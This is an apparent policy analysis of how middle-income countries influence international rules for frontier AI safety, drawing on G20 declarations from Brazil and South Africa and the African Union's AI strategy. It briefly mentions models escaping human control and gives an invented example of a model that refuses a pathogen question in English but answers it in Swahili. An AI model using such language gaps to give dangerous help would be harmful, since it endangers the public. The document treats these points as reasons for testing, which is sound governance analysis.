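# The role of middle-income countries in international rules for frontier AI safety

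## Which countries are meant, and what would count as shaping a rule?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. Governments worry that these models could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, or that the models could escape human control. In response, a patchwork of international rules has developed over the past few years. It consists of promises by the companies, arrangements for testing their models, and restrictions on the chips the models need. Most countries have no frontier developer, and China is the only middle-income country that has one. The question is whether middle-income countries can influence the rules for frontier AI safety or mainly receive rules made by others. A state that lives under rules it had no effective part in making is commonly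 called a *rule-taker*.

A US export-control directive of June 2026 illustrates what rule-taking can be like. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts that the directive required the American company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users in every country until the controls were lifted.

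Whether middle-income countries are always in that position depends on which countries are meant and what counts as influence.

### The middle-income group

Every July the World Bank sorts the world's economies into four groups by gross national income (GNI) per capita, which is roughly the total annual income of a country's residents divided by its population. It converts the figures into dollars using a method that smooths out short-term swings in exchange rates. The July 2026 classification covers 218 economies, uses 2025 incomes and applies until the end of June 2027, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026).

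| Group | GNI per capita in 2025 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | $1,175 or less | Ethiopia, Uganda |
| Lower-middle income | $1,176 to $4,635 | India, Kenya, Nigeria |
| Upper-middle income | $4,636 to $14,375 | Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa, Türkiye; also China |
| High income | more than $14,375 | Canada, Japan, United Arab Emirates |

The income thresholds come from Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026). The list of countries in the two lower groups comes from *World Bank Economy Classification by Country* (2026), and the list for the two upper groups comes from ACPE's *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026). Both reprint the World Bank's own list.

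This is a wide group, whose richest members can have twelve times the income per head of its poorest. A country can enter it, or move up within it, for reasons unrelated to diplomacy. Vietnam and the Philippines became upper-middle-income in July 2026, with $4,970 and $4,850 a head (Ang, 2026, *The World Bank has elevated Vietnam and the Philippines to upper-middle-income status*). Jordan joined them largely because its statisticians revised the national accounts and found the economy was nearly 10 per cent larger than they had thought, which gave it no obvious new bargaining power. Income per head also doesn't reflect a country's size. India is in a lower group than Mexico but has a far larger population. Still, anyone can check the income line, which is not true of the alternatives.

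"Middle-income countries" here means the World Bank's two middle-income groups without China. China is excluded because Chinese companies build frontier AI, so its government can order one of its own companies to run a test or hold back a model. The Brazilian or Kenyan government has to persuade a foreign company or another government. China may well leave the group soon anyway. Its GNI per capita in 2025 was $14,230, only $145 below the top of the group, according to Human Progress' *China Nearly Enters the World Bank's High-Income Group*. That income would have exceeded the previous year's threshold of $13,935, given in Our World in Data's *How does the World Bank classify countries by income?*, but the Bank raises the thresholds each year for inflation.

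### Middle powers and the Global South

Much of the writing on AI and international politics uses the terms "middle powers" or "the Global South" instead of "middle-income countries". The three terms refer to different sets of countries, though they are easy to confuse.

A middle power is a state with real diplomatic or economic weight that is not a great power. There is no agreed list, as Wulf (2026) notes in *The Role of Middle Powers in the Global Disorder*, which names, among others, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and South Africa. Canada is the clearest mismatch with the middle-income group. It is firmly high-income, but its prime minister, Mark Carney, placed it among the middle powers in a much-quoted speech at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Conversely, Togo became a lower-middle-income country in July 2026, but Wulf does not name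 it as a middle power.

The term "middle power" has acquired a narrower sense in writing about AI. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a paper about national strategies for gaining some control over AI, uses the term for countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aim to influence its development, use and governance. In this sense, whether a country is a middle power depends partly on its ambitions. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes middle powers as a group of advanced economies and includes India among them.

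A finding that "middle powers" have leverage over frontier AI may be true but tell us almost nothing about most middle-income countries. When Brookings argues that middle powers have bargaining power, it means Europe, Japan and South Korea. They supply the lithography machines, semiconductor materials and memory chips that the American industry depends on, and Kenya supplies none of these.

"Global South" is an even looser term. It usually means the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, and it has as much to do with history and political solidarity as with income. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, defines it as the countries outside the core of the AI industry and of rule-making, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which are both high-income. Moldova is upper-middle-income but lies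 in Europe, outside the term's usual geography.

Cai and Guan argue mainly that the South is not a bloc, and the same applies to the middle-income group. They sort countries by their capabilities and by what they want from AI governance. India and Brazil are in one class with the two Gulf states, as countries that seek technological and regulatory autonomy. Most members of the African Union, whose first concern is development, are in another. The eight countries in the table's middle rows are so different that there is no reason to expect them to want the same rule, let alone to have the same chance of getting it.

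### Where frontier AI is built

The definition of frontier AI is deliberately relative. A country that trains a model in 2026 equal to the best of 2024 has not joined the frontier. The category also has no sharp boundary, so counts of models are only a rough guide. South Korea's science ministry, using the research group Epoch AI's list of notable models, reports that the United States produced 59 in 2025, China 35 and South Korea eight. "Notable" is a lower bar than "frontier". Brookings, which cites these figures, adds that the Korean models do not match the best American and Chinese ones.

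Private investment in AI in 2025 was about $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed money. Chips and data centres are also concentrated. Cai and Guan reasonably infer that whoever commands these resources has an advantage in turning technical leadership into influence over rules. AI Frontiers concedes that policy made where the models are built has a similar advantage, but maintains that countries without frontier developers have a large say in how AI affects people's lives. Both claims can be true, since Kenya could govern the use of AI in its hospitals well without affecting how anyone trains or tests a frontier model.

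### Three kinds of rule

"Rule" has to cover a good deal here, since hardly any of the international arrangements for frontier AI are treaties.

A *safety norm* is a shared expectation of how companies should build, test or use frontier AI, usually without legal force. For example, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to state what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

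An *evaluation regime* is the set of arrangements that determines who tests frontier models, how they test them, what access they get, and what happens after the results. In 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies set up to test advanced models, jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Anthropic gave them access voluntarily. The institutes published their findings but had no power to stop the release.

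*Compute governance* means governing AI through the chips and data centres ("compute") that train and run it. In 2025 the United States required a licence to sell China the H20, a chip made by the American company Nvidia, and later reversed the decision.

Different actors control each kind of rule. Any country can in principle start a norm, because norms work by persuasion, but they are also the easiest kind of rule to ignore. Testing requires a developer that gives access to its model and people with the skills to test it. In compute governance, the government that controls an export can decide alone whether to license it. Countries without frontier AI are therefore likely to find norms the easiest to affect and compute governance the hardest.

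### Five steps of influence

"Influence" is a word that governments use generously about themselves. A delegation that attended a summit will say that it helped to shape the outcome, and sometimes it did. It helps to break the matter into steps:

1. *Being present.* The country has a seat where the rule is under discussion.
2. *Setting the agenda.* It gets a subject discussed that the others would have left out.
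3. *Changing the wording.* The text of the rule comes out different because of it.
4. *Adoption by the builders.* States or companies that build frontier AI accept that wording as applying to them.
5. *Changing conduct.* Those builders then train, test, release or withhold a model differently.

The case for caring about the first step is the one Carney (2026) made to the middle powers in *Davos 2026*: "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu." Cai and Guan, however, argue that developing countries can easily appear among the signatories of a text, and that real inclusion means being able to evaluate models, regulate what the state buys, build datasets and get access to computing power. They are surely right that signing is easy. But their standard measures what a country can do for itself, while the five steps measure its effect on the rule and on developers. A country could meet their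 standard in full without changing what any frontier developer does.

The largest gap is between the third step and the fifth, because diplomats who change a rule's wording still depend on developers to change what they build. The steps also need not happen in order. A country with a large enough market might change a developer's conduct through its own legislation, without any international text, and so reach the last step without taking the others.

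### Would the rule have been different?

Middle-income countries should count as having shaped a rule only if the rule would have been different without their participation. For example, a declaration could contain a sentence that Brazil proposed without Brazil having changed anything. France may have had the same sentence ready, or the United States may have accepted it because American companies were already doing what it recommended.

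We can only estimate whether a country shaped a rule, because nobody can rerun the negotiation. Dated drafts help because they show when a phrase was added. Records of who opposed the phrase also help, since a change that nobody opposed may have happened anyway. For the last two steps, the useful evidence is a company's policy and practice before and after the rule. A government's announcement of success is weak evidence, because governments tend to claim success whatever the outcome.

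The test can also miss influence that was real. Drafters who expect India to object may drop a clause before India ever sees the text, and the drafts will show nothing. Or two countries may stand behind the same demand: take Brazil away and South Africa would have made it, take South Africa away and Brazil would have, so that neither looks decisive although together they were. For this reason the test should remove the whole group and not one member at a time. Nor does passing it mean that the rule got better. Countries that water down a testing clause have shaped the rule as surely as those that strengthen one. (Whether influence over frontier AI is worth their effort in the first place is a further question.)

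In an invented example, forty governments meet to agree on a statement about testing frontier models. British and American officials have written the draft, which includes the sentence "Developers should test models for dangerous capabilities before release." Kenya and Indonesia worry that a model that refuses to explain in English how to culture a pathogen might explain it in Swahili or Indonesian.

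In step one, both countries send delegates, at the cost of some air fares. In step two, they persuade the chair to add an afternoon on languages to the draft agenda. In step three, the sentence gains the words "in every language in which they offer the model", although one delegation complains about the expense. In step four, the United States and China endorse the statement, and two developers copy the new clause into their published safety policies. In step five, one of those developers runs its pathogen tests in Swahili for the first time, finds that the model answers questions it refuses in English, and delays the release for a month to fix it.

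Under this test, if the company's own researchers had found the flaw a year earlier, and it had already paid for tests in thirty languages, it would have made the repair anyway. Kenya and Indonesia would have changed the statement, but the repair that followed would be a coincidence. If Japan had circulated the same clause a month before the meeting, even their influence on the wording would be doubtful. The case for their influence is strongest if the company had tested only in English, had argued against the clause, and began testing in Swahili after signing up to it. If the clause survived but neither the United States nor China endorsed the statement, and developers went on testing in English, Kenya and Indonesia would have reached only step three.

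## What did Brazil and South Africa achieve on AI as presidents of the G20?

Brazil chaired the G20 in 2024 and South Africa in 2025. The G20 is a forum of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Its members include the United States and China, so chairing it gives a middle-income country a year of unusually good access to the governments that oversee frontier developers. Brazil and South Africa mainly pressed for wider access to AI, and neither put the safety of frontier models on the agenda. The other members accepted a fair amount of their wording on access.

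### What a president controls

The G20 has no permanent secretariat, so the presiding country chooses the year's themes, decides which working groups and task forces will meet, runs the meetings and writes the first drafts. It can also commission expert reports, which the other members don't have to approve. South Africa commissioned such reports on subjects where it saw no chance of a progressive consensus, according to *South Africa's G20 Presidency in a Fragmented World* (Ramburuth, Muthayan and colleagues, 2026). They work for the Institute for Economic Justice, a South African think tank that sat in on the negotiations as an official partner of the government's team. They are therefore well informed but not quite neutral, although they often criticise the outcome.

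A G20 presidency normally ends with a leaders' declaration, which has no legal force. All members are supposed to agree on the text, so the presiding country can't decide it alone, and a single government can hold up a phrase it dislikes. On industrial policy, for example, South Africa began with principles for "green" policy but had to accept the word "sustainable" instead.

The president also doesn't control what happens afterwards, because the G20 can't compel anyone and the next president can let a project lapse. Stan (2026) points out in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* that the G20's wording still has some use, because national governments cite it when they act at home.

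Brazil and South Africa also had the advantage of following two other middle-income presidents, Indonesia in 2022 and India in 2023. T20 South Africa (2025), the network of think tanks that advised the South African presidency, thought this sequence had created momentum that could reshape global governance. India's declaration shows what the members had already accepted, which makes it easier to judge what Brazil and South Africa added.

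In that declaration, leaders gave AI one paragraph and three short pledges. They listed eleven matters that "must be addressed", including safety, privacy, bias and "appropriate human oversight". They promised a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation and more discussion of international governance for AI. They also reaffirmed the G20's 2019 AI principles. Anything Brazil or South Africa merely repeated from this paragraph can't count as their achievement.

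### Brazil: Maceió and Rio

The G20's digital ministers met in Maceió, Brazil, on 13 September 2024 and agreed on a joint declaration, which both the United States and China joined. According to heise online's *G20 countries want to guarantee equal opportunities in and with AI worldwide*, the ministers warned that AI could widen the digital divide within and between countries. They wanted developing countries to have better opportunities to build technical expertise, use data and computing resources, and benefit from open-source technology. The Brazilian presidency also presented a toolbox, made with UNESCO's support, for working out where a country could use AI.

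Two passages concern developers. In one, the ministers wanted AI systems to reflect a wide range of languages, cultures and places, and to be trained on diverse data so that they would not reproduce discrimination. In the other, they thought that methods for authenticating content could help people recognise AI-made fakes. The passage on languages is the nearest real counterpart to the invented Swahili clause in the previous section, but the ministers were worried about biased results and did not suggest testing models for dangerous capabilities in those languages.

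The declaration also let companies keep their technology to themselves, since technology transfer was to be "voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms". South Africa's declaration used the same wording a year later, and Ramburuth and colleagues argue that it allows intellectual property rules to limit developing countries' access.

Brazil probably set the agenda on access to AI at Maceió. According to heise online, the German digital minister, Volker Wissing, backed what he treated as a Brazilian initiative to promote AI in the global South. The presidency's own news service, G20 Brasil (2024), also announced that information integrity, meaning the fight against disinformation, would appear in a G20 ministerial declaration for the first time. Brazil's government had an interest in making that claim, but anyone can check it against earlier declarations.

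The G20 leaders adopted their declaration in Rio de Janeiro on 18 November 2024. Every member agreed to it, according to G20 Brasil. The leaders kept India's "pro-innovation" approach to AI and much of its list of values, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adoption of leaders declaration on artificial intelligence at 2024 Brazil G20 summit*. They gave the United Nations and other forums a role in international cooperation on AI, and wanted the views of both developed and developing countries to count there.

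They also addressed the effect of AI on workers, which India's paragraph had not mentioned, and welcomed their labour ministers' decision to draw up guidelines for safe and trustworthy AI in the workplace. This was the closest the Rio summit came to a new safety rule. The guidelines would concern how employers use AI, and a frontier developer could follow them without changing how it tests its models.

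The G7, a group of seven high-income democracies, had agreed in 2023 on a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, and the Seoul commitments on frontier safety were four months old by the time of the Maceió meeting. Brazil's diplomats could have borrowed much of their wording on frontier AI from these texts. They kept to their own themes instead, and in 2025 took AI to BRICS, a group of emerging powers that issued a separate statement on it.

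### South Africa: Cape Town and Johannesburg

South Africa created a task force on "artificial intelligence, data governance and innovation for sustainable development". The leaders in Rio had already praised the plan, so this was one idea that survived the handover between presidencies. The task force concluded in Cape Town on 30 September 2025 without a joint declaration. South Africa instead published the G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025), a type of text that the chair issues alone, often because the members could not agree on a joint one.

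South Africa did not explain in the statement why there was no joint text. The cause may have had little to do with AI safety, since the G20's working group on the digital economy had also ended without a joint text a day earlier. Relations between South Africa and the United States were deteriorating, and Ramburuth and colleagues describe disputes that year over intellectual property, gender and climate, particularly with the American and Argentine governments. The Cape Town statement mentions both intellectual property and women's empowerment.

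But a bad atmosphere alone doesn't explain it, because finance ministers still agreed on a declaration about debt in October, and trade ministers produced a communiqué after talks that the Americans attended. The likeliest explanation, though it is an inference, is that one or more members, probably including the United States, would not sign the digital texts.

The Cape Town statement is longer and more varied than anything the leaders adopted. In it, South Africa wrote about datasets in indigenous languages, AI in public services, open-source software, and watermarks for AI-made images. The closest it comes to frontier risk is an annex on data governance that mentions "agentic AI" (systems that carry out tasks on their own) as a challenge for governments.

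The statement also recognises national discretion, within international law: "jurisdictions are entitled to develop, adopt and regulate AI". This could have pleased almost anyone, since a Brazilian official could cite it to defend a strict AI law that American companies disliked, and an American official could cite it to defend having no such law. A government that wanted common rules for testing frontier models would have had more reason to worry, because the sentence gives every country an excuse to stay out of them.

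South Africa and the African Union, which joined the G20 in 2023, developed an "AI for Africa Initiative". They described it as a voluntary platform for cooperation between the African Union and the G20. Its purpose was to improve African countries' access to computing power, trained people, good datasets and infrastructure.

The leaders took up this section in Johannesburg on 22 November. In their declaration, they welcomed the launch of the initiative and reproduced most of the Cape Town passage (G20, 2025). One sentence, about developing African AI through voluntary contributions and long-term partnerships, is almost identical in the two texts. The leaders weakened another from a commitment to an encouragement. South Africa had written in Cape Town, "We will promote access to computing power in African countries," and the leaders wrote, "We encourage the promotion of access to computing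 power."

This passage is the best evidence of influence from either presidency, because a dated earlier version exists in South Africa's own name. It also seems unlikely that the passage would have appeared if the middle-income countries had not been in the G20. No rich country had proposed anything similar for computing power, though one could have in principle, since Germany had launched an African investment scheme during its own presidency.

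It is unclear whether the governments that matter most for frontier AI accepted the passage. The United States boycotted the summit. allAfrica's *What Africa Stands to Gain from the Historic G20 Leaders' Declaration* (2025) reports that Argentina opposed the declaration. Ramburuth and colleagues nevertheless call the outcome a consensus and explain how South Africa achieved it. The final round of talks ran an additional 23 hours. The declaration opens with "We, Leaders of the G20, who gathered in Johannesburg", which excluded the absent Americans without naming them. Argentina was also able to state its discontent at the summit.

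South Africa's diplomacy was skilful, and China was among the countries that agreed to the text. But the United States, which has the most authority over frontier developers, did not adopt it.

### The three declarations compared

The table sets the AI passages of the three leaders' declarations side by side. The Rio column follows Digital Policy Alert's summary.

| | New Delhi, 2023 | Rio, 2024 | Johannesburg, 2025 |
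|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | One of eleven matters to address | One of several values for regulation; guidelines planned for AI at work | One of twelve matters to address; the stated aim is now "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI |
| Testing of models | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Catastrophic risk | Nothing beyond "mitigate risks" | Nothing | Nothing beyond "mitigate risks" |
| Access to compute | Nothing | Nothing | Encouraged for African countries |
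| National discretion | Nothing explicit | Nothing explicit | Nothing explicit |
| Approach to regulation | "Pro-innovation" | "Pro-innovation" | No such phrase |
| International cooperation | More discussion of "international governance for AI" | Through the UN and other forums | Through the UN and "other relevant existing fora" |

Some of the changes are smaller than they look. The Johannesburg list repeats India's eleven matters in the same order and adds only data governance. The phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy", which sounds like a step towards frontier safety, had already appeared in the title of a UN General Assembly resolution sponsored by the United States in March 2024. China sponsored another resolution that July on helping countries to build AI capacity, and South Africa welcomed both in Cape Town. Much of the vocabulary of the two presidencies was therefore already in use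 before Maceió, with the backing of either the United States or China.

Ramburuth and colleagues credit the Johannesburg declaration with including developing countries and recognising the UN's role. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, the Rio declaration had made both points a year earlier, so Brazil deserves more of the credit. Ramburuth and colleagues also point out that South Africa's declaration dropped Rio's wording on closing the digital divide and including workers. They argue, with some justification, that the phrase about other forums weakens the UN's position, because a government that dislikes the UN can choose another forum.

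The phrase "pro-innovation" disappeared between Rio and Johannesburg, which may be a real change. American officials would probably have defended it, but they weren't there. Governments can still rely on the phrase, because the leaders in Johannesburg recalled the commitments they had made in New Delhi and Rio. The words "international governance for AI" had also gone by Johannesburg, and the leaders wrote only of cooperation and further discussion, which anyone hoping for binding rules will see as a loss.

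The national discretion clause from Cape Town does not appear in the leaders' declaration. The clearest addition of the two presidencies is therefore access to computing power, which concerns who gets to use chips. The leaders did not address the export licences and reporting duties that governments use to control chips.

None of the three mentions frontier risks, such as biological weapons or loss of human control, and none covers testing before release or what a developer should do when a test goes badly. Brazil and South Africa reached step three of the five (changing the wording) on access to AI, but did not reach step two (setting the agenda) on frontier safety.

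South Africa's omission of frontier model testing looks like a choice of priorities rather than a result of the need for consensus, although the United States might well have vetoed anything stronger. South Africa issued the Cape Town statement alone and needed no other country's signature, yet it wrote nothing about testing frontier models. A chair is expected to reflect the discussion fairly, which may have limited what it could add. But South Africa could also have commissioned an expert report on the subject, and the three that Ramburuth and colleagues list are about inequality, African debt and growth, and industrial policy. Its priorities may have changed since then, as it signed a call on frontier models in September 2026.

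### Is access to AI a safety policy?

Defenders of the two presidencies can answer that this comparison defines safety too narrowly. People in Brazil and South Africa are already exposed to systems trained mostly on data from other languages and societies. If a hospital's software gives bad advice in Zulu, the patient has a safety problem, whether or not the model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. T20 South Africa argues that governments should combine risk-based approaches with attention to rights and to the human development that allows people to exercise them. A 2024 joint statement by the G20's civil-society and other outside groups took a similar line, covering decent work, social justice and non-discrimination alongside compliance with safety standards, according to Data Privacy Brasil, a research organisation that took part.

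A more practical version of this defence is that a country can't check what a developer tells it about a model unless it has computers to run tests on and people who know how to run them. On this view, South Africa was right to start with access to computing power, because oversight depends on it. There is also a political argument, which is that governments are unlikely to support safety rules that they expect to shut them out of the technology. A G20 president who wanted the African Union's help with frontier safety in 2030 might therefore sensibly start by working on access to chips in 2025.

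Much of this is right, and the point about languages also applies to frontier models, as the invented example showed. But Brazil and South Africa did not make the connection in the texts. The leaders in Johannesburg encouraged access to computing power for "AI development and adoption in Africa". They could have added "and testing", probably without objection from those present. Wider access alone also does not reduce the dangers that frontier rules are meant to address. If a new model can help someone to culture a pathogen, a data centre in Lagos makes it safer only if somebody there examines the model and the developer has to take the findings into account.

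The defence therefore holds for safety in the use of AI, where the two presidencies had something of their own to contribute. For frontier safety, it describes a first stage that might lead to influence later. The value of that stage depends on whether anyone pays for the chips and the training.

### What lasted

In their declaration, the G20 leaders gave AI for Africa no budget, staff or deadline and referred only to voluntary contributions. iAfrica reported at the time that participating countries would be able to share computing power, datasets and training, and that timelines and operational details would follow. It also reported a separate $100 million Digital Inclusion Fund for African start-ups from the B20, the G20's business forum. The fund was still looking for its main investors and was not yet open to applications.

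G20 leaders can attach money to African projects when it is available. In the same declaration, they noted a World Bank fund for the Compact with Africa, the German investment scheme. Ramburuth and colleagues report an initial €10 million for the fund from Germany and its partners. AI for Africa had no equivalent funding when it launched a year ago, though contributions may have arrived since. Still, a platform that depends on voluntary contributions needs a government to keep asking for them, and South Africa's G20 presidency ended within days of the launch.

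South Africa's other project, the Technology Policy Assistance Facility, has better prospects because UNESCO runs it. This online service helps governments draft AI policies using other countries' experience. It could help a ministry in Accra or Jakarta regulate AI better, but it gives the ministry no power over a developer in California.

Ramburuth and colleagues quote Professor Danny Bradlow, who found the declaration as a whole "almost totally devoid of commitments for which states can be held accountable". Their own criticism is milder, but they ask what is delaying these voluntary frameworks.

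The United States, which took over the G20 presidency without a formal handover, had no interest in putting them into effect. A few days after the Johannesburg summit, President Trump announced that he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit in Miami. If he holds to that, South Africa will not be there to defend the work of the AI task force it set up. Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* that by July 2026 sources were saying the American presidency had hollowed out the G20's agenda.

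AI stayed on the agenda, but the approach changed sharply. In September the Americans hosted a two-day meeting in North Carolina, where Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia appeared in person and Elon Musk by video. According to Stan, a White House official said beforehand that Washington would ask members not to create new institutions for governing AI. Canada had signalled that it would argue for more attention to public trust and safety. The American request would rule out the sort of body that might one day have given African or Latin American experts a part in testing models. It would not close AI for Africa, which already exists and has no oversight role.

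The Miami summit is due on 14 and 15 December. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a collection of leaders' views published for the summit, lists growth, energy and technology as themes on its cover, with a promise of support for "super intelligence" below technology.

The most pointed warning about AI risk to reach the G20 in 2026 had no obvious connection to the task force that South Africa had created. Stan reports that the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, told finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability.

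Britain takes the G20 presidency for 2027 and intends to broker a global agreement on AI, which Brazil and South Africa did not do. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced the plan in September 2026 and said Britain would act as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). The leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*).

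The proposed agreement, called the Manchester Compact, would cover human intervention in AI systems, incident reporting, and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Britain wants this agreement before it passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

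The plan may fail. EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026) points to the White House's opposition to any global governance of AI. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on Politico's coverage, adds China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a tight timetable. Even so, the plan shows that a president can put frontier safety before the G20 if it wants to. Britain has advantages that South Africa lacked, including its AI safety institute, and public alarm about AI is greater than it was in 2025, but a president needs neither to choose the agenda.

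The order of G20 presidencies is now unfavourable to middle-income countries. South Korea follows Britain in 2028, according to allAfrica's *G20 Leaders Announce Plans to Broaden Africa's Role in Group*, so three high-income countries will have held the chair in a row. India, Brazil and Indonesia will have to negotiate from drafts written by others. Under consensus, they could still refuse to sign in Manchester unless they won concessions, such as a role for their own institutes in the independent safety checks. But the Greek headline describes Burnham's project as a "coalition of the willing". If Britain gives up on unanimity and signs with whichever countries agree, it will no longer need the consent of India, Brazil or Indonesia.

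## What does the African Union's AI strategy say about safety, and has it been carried out?

The African Union (AU) has 55 member states, some of which are low-income rather than middle-income. It already had its own AI strategy when it worked with South Africa on the AI for Africa Initiative. Ministers from the member states adopted this strategy, the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), at a meeting of the AU's Executive Council in Accra, Ghana, on 18 and 19 July 2024. It is mainly about development. Only a few of its sentences could apply to frontier models, and the AU has been slow to set up the bodies that would act on them.

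### A plan without legal force

The strategy is not a treaty, so member states have no legal duty to follow it. The AU leaves them the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for carrying it out, mainly by writing national AI strategies.

There was a practical case for adopting a strategy rather than a treaty. The AU adopted the Malabo Convention, a treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, in 2014, but it did not enter into force until June 2023. An AI treaty adopted in 2024 would take effect in 2033 on the same timetable. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* says the strategy calls for an African Charter on Trustworthy AI, which might have been a first step towards firmer commitments, but the AU's text does not mention such a charter.

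The strategy has five focus areas: gaining AI's benefits, addressing its risks, building capabilities such as electricity, computing power and skills, cooperating within Africa and abroad, and attracting investment. The AU divides these into fifteen action areas. By a rough count, nine are about using AI, for example in farming, public services and start-ups, or finding the means to do so. The other six cover governance, information integrity, ethics, technical standards for safety and security, cooperation among African states, and participation in global governance.

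The AU planned two phases. In the first, which covers 2025 and 2026 and ends this month, it would create governance frameworks, help members write national strategies, train officials and look for funding. After a review in 2027, it would start the main projects in 2028 and finish by 2030.

### Safety mostly means security and misuse

The AU requires AI systems in Africa to be "safe and secure". By this it means that unauthorised people cannot get into them, that data does not leak, and that someone finds and contains any breach quickly. This is roughly the ordinary meaning of IT security. A frontier model could fully meet this definition and still tell authorised users how to culture a pathogen.

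The AU then lists a wider set of threats, including cyberattacks, fraud, images of child sexual abuse, synthetic media that erode trust in government, and physical dangers from the use of AI in power grids and military systems. It took this list from an annex to a British government discussion paper on frontier AI, so it knew of at least some of the debate about frontier AI. The AU used the list to describe what people might do with AI in Africa, and did not discuss what developers should test for before release.

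Elsewhere in the strategy, the AU sorts the main risks into four groups: harm to the environment; bias and loss of privacy; structural problems such as lost jobs and unequal access; and threats to African values, including election manipulation and the misuse of indigenous knowledge. The strategy does not mention biological weapons. Human control comes up in the AU's account of a 2021 resolution in which the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called on governments to maintain it.

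A few passages come closer to frontier safety. The AU wants its Commission, which serves as its secretariat, to lead Africa's part in global debates on the "future planetary and existential risks of AI". It also asks member states to develop rules for "advanced and complex AI Systems". It suggests paying people to find dangerous flaws in AI systems, including through red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

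The most ambitious of these proposals is for an independent regional ethics board. It would review applications from research groups that want to build "novel, large-scale AI systems" with significant effects on African societies. Taken literally, this covers the next model from OpenAI or Google, since people in Lagos and Nairobi will use it. The board would then be a kind of evaluation regime that acts before a model exists. But the AU did not explain who would have to apply or what would happen to a group that did not, so a developer in California would have no reason to apply.

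The action area on technical standards, one of the fifteen, also lacks detail. The AU names no standard in its chapter on safety, where the actions are an expert group on peace and security, a centre of excellence, better cybersecurity, awareness-raising and an annual conference. African countries do help write standards elsewhere, and now make up about a quarter of the countries working on AI standards in ISO, the international standards body, according to African Business' *Africa stakes its claim in global AI governance* (2026). The magazine sees this as a shift towards shaping global norms, but taking part doesn't by itself show that African countries influence them.

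The AU is more practical on global governance. Its strategy explains why Africans are missing from the talks: most meetings take place in expensive cities in rich countries, ministries often don't hear about them in time, some of the discussion is too technical for the officials who attend, and many African experts have moved abroad. It proposes training for diplomats, a website listing important events, workshops to agree on African positions beforehand, and bids to host meetings in Africa. These measures would help African states with the first of the five steps, being present, but the strategy contains no position on frontier safety for them to argue.

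The emphasis on development is easy to defend. The AU estimates that existing data centres met only about 10 per cent of African demand. *Strategy as governance* (Yilma and Wodajo, 2026) finds the same emphasis on opportunity across African AI policies. The OECD, reporting on a workshop in Nairobi with officials from 12 African countries, says that AI for farmers depends less on frontier models than on good data, affordable services and advice that farmers trust. An agriculture ministry could reasonably care more about soil maps than model evaluations, but a government with those priorities will have little to contribute when others write the rules for frontier models.

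### Who wrote it, and what they changed

Work on an African approach began in 2019, when an AU committee on communications and technology asked for a working group to study, among other things, "a common African stance on AI". The same committee approved an outline of the strategy in November 2023. The Commission held online consultations in April 2024, had a draft in May and took the final text to ministers in July. Akana and King'ori, in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, describe the consultations as an attempt to understand African needs better and to make people aware of the risks.

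The contributors whom the AU thanks by name include officials from its own departments, the AU Working Group on AI, the African Development Bank and regional blocs in East, West, Central and southern Africa, as well as several staff members of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. The AU's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), published in May, acknowledged UNESCO's "Technical and Financial support". By July, the AU thanked UNESCO only for technical support, though UNESCO had presumably already spent the money by then.

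The AU's strategy clearly shows UNESCO's influence. It recommends UNESCO's method for assessing the ethical impact of AI systems, draws repeatedly on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, and gives several pages to media literacy, a subject on which UNESCO trains teachers and officials. This influence may help explain why the strategy has so much about ethics and so little about dangerous capabilities. African states were among the UNESCO members that unanimously adopted the 2021 recommendation, so it would be unfair to call the strategy a foreign text.

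In its documents, the African Union consistently rejects imported ethics and regulatory "mimicry", as the Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge points out. Yet on safety in particular, its AI strategy relies on concepts from elsewhere. The strategy takes its list of safety threats from Britain and names European, Canadian and British regulation as possible models.

Between the May draft and the final strategy, the AU added an action area on information integrity and media literacy, raising the total from fourteen to fifteen, although the draft already had a chapter on the subject. It also cut some language on rights from the summary, which no longer includes ethnic minorities among the groups at risk of discrimination, "freedom of expression" among the opportunities that AI offers, or a passage about human rights "due diligence" by start-ups. It is unclear who asked for these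 cuts, and the final strategy still has plenty on human rights and gender equality.

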